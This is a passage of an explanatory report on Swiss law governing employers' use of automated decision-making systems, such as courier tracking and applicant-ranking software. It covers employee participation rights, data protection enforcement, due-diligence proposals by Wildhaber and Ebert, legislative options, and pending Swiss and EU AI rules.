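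Discrimination is also hard to prove. The courier knows only their own times and would need those of colleagues to show a pattern, while the employer may not know how a product it bought weighs the data. Wildhaber, Lohmann and Kasper concluded that even reforming traditional discrimination law would do little to address algorithmic discrimination, and they did not change that assessment after looking at American and European rules.

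Data protection law seems more promising because it applies earlier. It limits which data an employer may collect and how long it may keep them, so an employee can object to the use of irrelevant data without first proving that a group was harmed. But the walking times are relevant to the job, so a rule on relevance would not remove that proxy. A company that keeps no data on age or disability will also find it harder to check its system for bias. Wildhaber and Ebert place even more hope in collective participation, through which employees can question a system as a group.

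### A right to be heard but no veto

The Participation Act gives employees in workplaces with at least 50 staff the right to employee representation. In smaller workplaces, or where nobody has set up a representative body, employees exercise their participation rights themselves. A personnel committee that management appoints does not count as employee representation.

The employer must inform employee representatives in good time about everything they need to know for their work. A brief, comprehensible description of an ADM system is enough, and the source code can usually remain secret. Employees also have a right to be consulted on health and safety. They can make proposals, and the employer must discuss these with them before deciding and give reasons if it does not follow them. Wildhaber and Ebert did not find a structured process of this kind in any of their case studies, and in the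 project's survey only 9 percent of companies consulted their workforce before deciding to buy a system.

Individual employees can't waive these collective rights by consenting to data processing, and an employee representation's approval of a tracking system doesn't count as each courier's consent.

Swiss employees have co-decision rights on some matters, including certain questions of working time and Sunday work, but not on monitoring. In Germany, the works council (the elected body of the staff) has a mandatory say in introducing and using technical devices meant to monitor behaviour or performance. In Austria, technical systems for controlling employees need the works council's approval. A German delivery company would have to agree on its targets with the works council, while a Swiss one can hear employees' objections, for example about snow, and still keep its targets unchanged. Swiss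 law nonetheless meets the standards of the Council of Europe and the International Labour Organization, which do not require co-decision on monitoring.

Even the right to consultation depends on whether an ADM system concerns health. Wildhaber and Ebert argue that every system that can monitor staff concerns health, because the rule on monitoring is part of a health ordinance and an employer who needs such a system for other reasons must reduce its effects on health. Management can't see all of these effects from outside. SECO's guidance calls for employees to take part in planning and installing the system and in deciding when it operates and how long it stores data. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, also stated in 2020 that employers must take account of participation rights when they decide on protective measures.

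The 2009 ruling supports the objection that if Article 26 prohibits only systems that can harm health, a harmless system may not be a health matter, and the employer need not consult anyone about it. Wildhaber and Ebert reply that somebody has to examine the risks before knowing whether a system is harmless, and that it makes sense to involve employees. This is persuasive for delivery tracking, where constant time pressure is an obvious risk. For a dashboard of overtime figures, it shows that consultation would be sensible, but not quite that the law requires it. Wildhaber and Ebert themselves list the point among the law's uncertainties. Their argument also seems not to cover software that ranks outside applicants, because such software does not monitor staff.

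Federal employees have a clearer right to be consulted before their employer creates or changes any system that processes staff data, whether or not it affects health. In the private sector, collective agreements between unions and employers could grant the same right, but most only repeat the general rules on health and safety. One exception is Swisscom, which has agreed with its unions on principles for the use of data.

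### Why breaches rarely have consequences

A courier who believes the tracking is illegal can sue, but has little to gain. Harm to privacy or peace of mind is hard to prove and to value in money, and Swiss law has no punitive damages. The CHF 5,000 in the phone case was compensation for a search of intimate messages, so a claim about door-to-door timings would probably bring less. Couriers may also be unable to combine their claims, because companies change their algorithms and each courier may have faced a different version. Above all, the employer can dismiss a troublesome employee and give another reason.

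Employees can have monitoring data excluded from evidence and still lose their jobs. In one case, the Federal Supreme Court excluded some of the evidence about an employee's visits to pornographic websites but upheld the dismissal without notice. In another, it excluded the results of spyware used secretly on an employee's computer, and the dismissal could not stand without them.

Collective action would let individual employees stay anonymous, but it faces procedural barriers. If a depot with 40 couriers has no employee representative body, all 40 must sue together to enforce their participation rights. If it has one, scholars disagree on whether that body can sue. Wildhaber and Ebert think it should be able to, since the staff elected it for this purpose. The body's members also have limited protection, because the Federal Supreme Court allows employers to dismiss them for economic reasons.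 Trade unions have no participation rights of their own within a company, but they can ask a court to declare that an employer has violated the staff's participation rights.

Such a declaration has little effect on the employer, because the Participation Act contains no sanctions. Parliament left them out deliberately, and critics call the act a toothless tiger. Anyone may report a breach to the authority that enforces the Labour Act, but this seldom leads to a penalty, and labour inspectors usually step in only after a system has harmed employees' health.

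The revised Data Protection Act has strengthened public enforcement since September 2023. Before then, the federal commissioner could only issue recommendations, which companies were free to ignore. Now the commissioner can investigate when there are sufficient signs of a breach and issue binding orders, so a courier can report the tracking system instead of suing. Employers must also assess the impact in advance if their data processing may pose a high risk to employees' personality or fundamental rights, and describe their protective measures. But the Act gives a right to information only to individual couriers, so the employee representation has to rely on its separate right to information under the Participation Act.

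## What the researchers recommend to employers and lawmakers

Employees gain little by suing, so much depends on what an employer does before it starts using a system. In *Big Data in the workplace*, Ebert, Wildhaber and Adams-Prassl (2021) propose Privacy Due Diligence, a process by which an employer finds, reduces, tracks and reports risks to employees' privacy. It would add to existing safeguards. The researchers proposed it after surveying legal and technical solutions and finding both potential and shortcomings.

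The team's lawyers trust consent the least of those solutions, although it is the most familiar. In the summary *People analytics in private-law employment relationships*, Kasper points out that people who face constant requests for consent stop reading what they agree to. Kasper, who wrote before the Federal Supreme Court's 2021 judgment, adds that employees can consent to the processing of data unrelated to the job only if the processing benefits them, and concludes that valid consent at work is very rare. Job applicants are hardly freer, since someone who refuses a software screening may no longer be considered for the job.

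Anonymous data are useful for statistics, but a tool that helps an employer decide whom to invite has to identify people. Technical transparency is also limited, because an employer can't explain what a supplier keeps secret. Wildhaber and Ebert also object that data protection law relies mostly on individuals to protect themselves, by refusing consent beforehand or suing afterwards. Due diligence makes the employer responsible for protecting them.

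The model comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, states must protect people from abuses by companies, and companies must respect human rights and help repair harm they have contributed to. Due diligence resembles ordinary risk management, except that it concerns risks to people. A company deals first with whatever could harm people most severely, even though its own risk register might put something else at the top, such as a failed software launch.

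Privacy here also means more than data protection. If managers can see who writes to whom, for example, employees can hardly organise freely, even if the company stores every message securely.

### Buying a hiring tool

In their 2023 legal opinion, Wildhaber and Ebert set out four steps for ADM systems and extend them beyond privacy to other rights, such as health and freedom from discrimination. The steps would apply, for example, if the delivery company wanted to buy software that ranks applicants for courier jobs.

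The company starts with an impact assessment before it signs the contract. It describes what the software measures, what could go wrong and what it will tell people about the system. It also consults employee representatives and experts, and gives particular weight to the people the software could affect most. This is difficult in hiring because applicants have no representatives in the company. The company could ask recently hired couriers, and perhaps some applicants it rejected.

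Kasper developed a list of warning signs for this kind of assessment. Risk rises if a system:

- applies knowledge to people instead of only gathering it;
- widens the imbalance of power;
- combines sources to infer things people can't know about;
- targets particular persons;
- processes data on a large scale.

The hiring tool targets particular people and applies knowledge to them when the employer already has most of the power. If it searches applicants' social media, it probably also shows the third sign. A route planner that uses average times per street would show few of these signs.

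Wildhaber and Ebert expect employers to check whether the training data are representative before using the software. The main difficulty is that the supplier may not disclose the data. An employer could make disclosure a condition of purchase, or test the software on old job applications, which doesn't require the source code. A large company can probably insist on disclosure, but a small one may have to trust the supplier or do without the product.

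Next, the company lists its existing safeguards, looks for gaps and fills the most serious ones first. Say 400 people apply and a recruiter reads the 50 applications that the software ranks highest. The recruiter can catch a mistakenly low score among those 50, but nobody checks the other 350. The recruiter could also read a random sample of the rejected applications without seeing their scores.

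Once the software is running, the company has to check whether its measures work, using both figures and feedback from inside and outside the company. If the software recommends 40 of 200 men but only 10 of 100 women, women are half as likely as men to be recommended. This doesn't prove discrimination, but the company should look for the cause, which might be a preference for CVs without gaps. It should also count how often recruiters depart from the ranking, because if they never do, their review is probably a formality.

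The company repeats the assessment every year and whenever it has a specific reason, such as buying another tool, because tools that are harmless on their own can cause harm when combined. It also tells employees what it changed in response to their views.

Finally, the company reports on the risks it found, what it did about them and how well that worked. Wildhaber and Ebert want the company to publish the impact assessment, except for confidential technical and commercial details, and to give it to employees and their representatives in a form they can understand.

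### Who answers for the software

Ebert and Wildhaber argue in *Piercing the Veil of Opacity* (2021) that the employer, as the operator of the software, should remain primarily responsible, supported by strong human oversight. This would apply, for example, when a rejected applicant asks for an explanation and is told that the software made the choice.

This allocation is sensible because the applicant has no contract with the supplier and may not know its name, whereas the employer chose the product and can negotiate its terms. "Primarily" also allows the supplier to share the blame, for instance if it concealed a defect. But oversight is the weak point, since people so seldom overrule a system. A recruiter needs time, information and permission to disagree with the ranking, or the company has only added a person who can take the blame.

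### Why an employer would bother

The Guiding Principles do not compel the delivery company to do any of this. Wildhaber and Ebert appeal partly to its self-interest, arguing that employees who have a say are less likely to trick a system and that early talks show the company whether a planned system will meet resistance. They add that many global companies already follow the Guiding Principles, and that people affected by a Swiss company can ask for mediation at the National Contact Point, a government office that promotes responsible business conduct.

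The argument from self-interest is fairly convincing when companies track couriers, who can spoil the data if they resent the system. It is much weaker for hiring, where the company may not notice the harm because rejected applicants give it no further data and rarely learn why they failed.

One option Wildhaber and Ebert give lawmakers is to make due diligence compulsory. They point to France, which passed a due diligence law in 2017, and Germany, whose supply chain law took effect in 2023. The impact assessment under the Swiss Data Protection Act is similar, but employers don't have to publish it.

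Bilić (2025) has since examined human rights due diligence as a way to protect privacy at work. Bilić lists weak laws and business practices, along with the demands of workers and their representatives, as obstacles to properly balancing privacy with managers' powers. Due diligence doesn't remove the conflict between workers' demands and managers' powers, since a company can consult everyone properly and still face demands it considers excessive.

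### A menu for lawmakers

Wildhaber and Ebert present a selection of legal options without ranking them or estimating their costs. The main options would make the following changes at the delivery company.

| Option | Effect at the delivery company |
|---|---|
| Name ADM systems expressly in the rules on information and consultation | The company could no longer argue that its tracking system has nothing to do with health |
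| Make employee representation mandatory from, say, 50, 100 or 250 staff | Couriers would have an elected body even if nobody had asked for one |
| Let the employee representation call in experts | A statistician could examine the delivery targets |
| Introduce co-decision on ADM systems | The company would need consent before using the system |
| Give the employee representation standing to sue | The body could go to court on the couriers' behalf |
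| Fine breaches of participation rights | Skipping the consultation would cost the company money |
| Require impact assessments that involve employees | The company would have to look for problems, such as snow, before the launch |

The researchers are firmest about information and consultation, which they say must cover the development, purchase, configuration and use of a system, as well as later changes that could worsen working conditions. They also suggest clarifying that every system capable of monitoring staff concerns health. This might not need a new statute, because the clarification could go in the health ordinance or its official guidance. Co-decision rights would be a much bigger change, since employees could then block a system.

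Several options depend on other measures. Employee representatives who can sue also need money for the case, so Wildhaber and Ebert propose rules on funding collective complaints. They also want the representatives to be better protected against dismissal. More action by labour inspectors would require many more inspectors. Expert advice would do little to help representatives who heard about a system only after the company had bought it.

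Some ideas in the opinion came from syndicom, the union that commissioned it. Wildhaber and Ebert cite the union's demands for additional staff representatives on AI and data, protection for employees who report improper use, and a due diligence process that employers set up with employee representatives or the union. Their inclusion in the opinion is therefore not independent support for the union's programme.

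### Agreements first

Despite this long list, Wildhaber and Ebert advise employers and unions to try collective agreements before anyone revises the law. These agreements can fit a particular industry and change faster than a statute. A delivery company and a union could agree that the company won't use door-to-door times in appraisals, or that targets don't apply on icy days.

Wildhaber and Ebert give the example of Swisscom, whose collective agreement with the unions syndicom and transfair includes a set of "smart data" principles. They say these principles clarify grey areas in the use of data. An annex expressly gives employees participation rights over the principles and over staff appraisal systems, which settles in advance whether participation rights apply to such systems.

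Swisscom is an unusually favourable case, however. By law, its staff must have appropriate representation on the board of directors, and it negotiates with two unions. Wildhaber and Ebert also give no evidence of how the principles have changed its use of data. They concede that companies seldom use collective agreements in this way and recommend raising awareness of the option. That may help where nobody has thought of it, but an employer who knows about it may still see no reason to accept limits. Unions would probably get more such agreements if employees had a legal right to bargain with, such as co-decision in Germany.

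### Kasper's more radical plan

Kasper wants to rebuild the enforcement of data protection around professionalisation and democratisation. Professionalisation means any measure that leads employers to comply from the start, such as training or an impact assessment. Democratisation gives control to parties other than the employer, including employees, their representatives, public authorities and civil society.

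In the delivery company, a trained project manager might notice that the tracking system stores more than route planning requires. If the manager missed it or stayed silent, employee representatives or the authority could step in. Kasper's summary, *People analytics in private-law employment relationships*, also includes technical tools for individuals, such as simple browser settings for controlling how their data is used. Other proposals are to let associations sue and to have outsiders examine algorithms.

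The plan addresses a real weakness, since untrained employers and isolated employees are unlikely to enforce the law. Some of it is compatible with the current Data Protection Act, but the full plan would change the Act's basic concepts. Wildhaber and Ebert consider another total revision hardly achievable politically. The last one had taken effect only two months before they finished their opinion. They therefore consider collective participation more useful for now.

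### Resistance in Bern

Even modest proposals to strengthen employee participation have failed. Wildhaber and Ebert list a 2011 motion, which called for wider participation rights for all employees, and postulates from 2016 and 2020. A motion instructs the government to act, while a postulate only asks it to examine a question. The 2020 postulate asked whether employees needed stronger rights when employers introduce electronic monitoring.

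The Federal Council opposed it, preferring to leave the details to collective agreements between employers and unions. It could cite the Participation Act, which Parliament deliberately limited to a framework. This position resembles Wildhaber and Ebert's advice to try agreements first, but they keep legislation available as a further step. The government's approach also does not help couriers whose employer has no collective agreement.

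Another objection to fines is that they would turn the Participation Act from private law, which the parties enforce themselves, into public law, which the state enforces. Wildhaber and Ebert cite one author, Derrer Belladore, as critical of a stricter act for this reason, but they don't set out the argument. Employers who fear penalties might consult employees only to complete a checklist. Even then, employees would at least learn that a system is coming, whereas most companies now buy one without any consultation.

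In *KI in der Schweiz* (2026), the business federation economiesuisse also rejects an AI-specific law, particularly one on the EU model, and accepts only selective, flexible changes to existing laws where necessary. A clarification in the health ordinance would at least be a change of that kind, but new supervisory bodies or a general right of co-decision would go much further.

### Pending Swiss and European rules

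Parliamentary initiative 23.438, which the Green group submitted on 15 June 2023, would close the gap that exempts recommendations from the rule on automated decisions. According to datenrecht.ch, the proposed Article 21bis of the Data Protection Act mostly copies Article 21 but covers decisions based largely on AI instead of those based "exclusively" on automated processing. People significantly affected by such decisions would have the same rights to information, a hearing and a human review.

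At the delivery company, an applicant rejected by a recruiter mainly because of a low AI score would gain these rights. The company would not have to tell someone who got the job, because the proposal exempts contracts where the person's request succeeds. A more troubling exemption would remove the rights if the person had expressly consented to an AI-supported decision, since employers could put that consent in the application form. The proposal might also not cover simple scoring formulas that don't count as AI, although they can be ADM systems under Wildhaber and Ebert's definition.

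Wildhaber and Ebert cite the initiative as a response to the gap in Article 21. Their opinion appeared five months after the initiative and so can't have prompted it. According to datenrecht.ch, the reasons given for the initiative refer to the growing use of AI as decision support and to the EU's planned AI law, not to the St. Gallen project.

In February 2025, the Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to adapt Swiss law accordingly, with sector-specific changes where possible. It set the end of 2026 as the deadline for a draft. It aims to strengthen innovation, protect fundamental rights and maintain public trust in AI. In this context, lawyers have discussed whether to extend Article 21 to partly automated decisions, which could revive the idea behind the Green initiative. The convention does not itself give Swiss employees co-decision on ADM systems.

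The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to select applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on personal behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. Suppliers must document such systems and explain their limits to the companies that use them. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using one at the workplace, but the Act gives neither a veto.

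The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A separate ban on most uses of AI to infer emotions at work has applied since February 2025.

The Act can apply to a Swiss company that uses a system's output in the EU, for example to choose couriers for a depot in Germany. A company that hires only in Switzerland may benefit indirectly, because a supplier that has to document its hiring software for EU customers can give Swiss customers the same documents. These would make the impact assessment easier, but the Swiss company would still have to ask for them.
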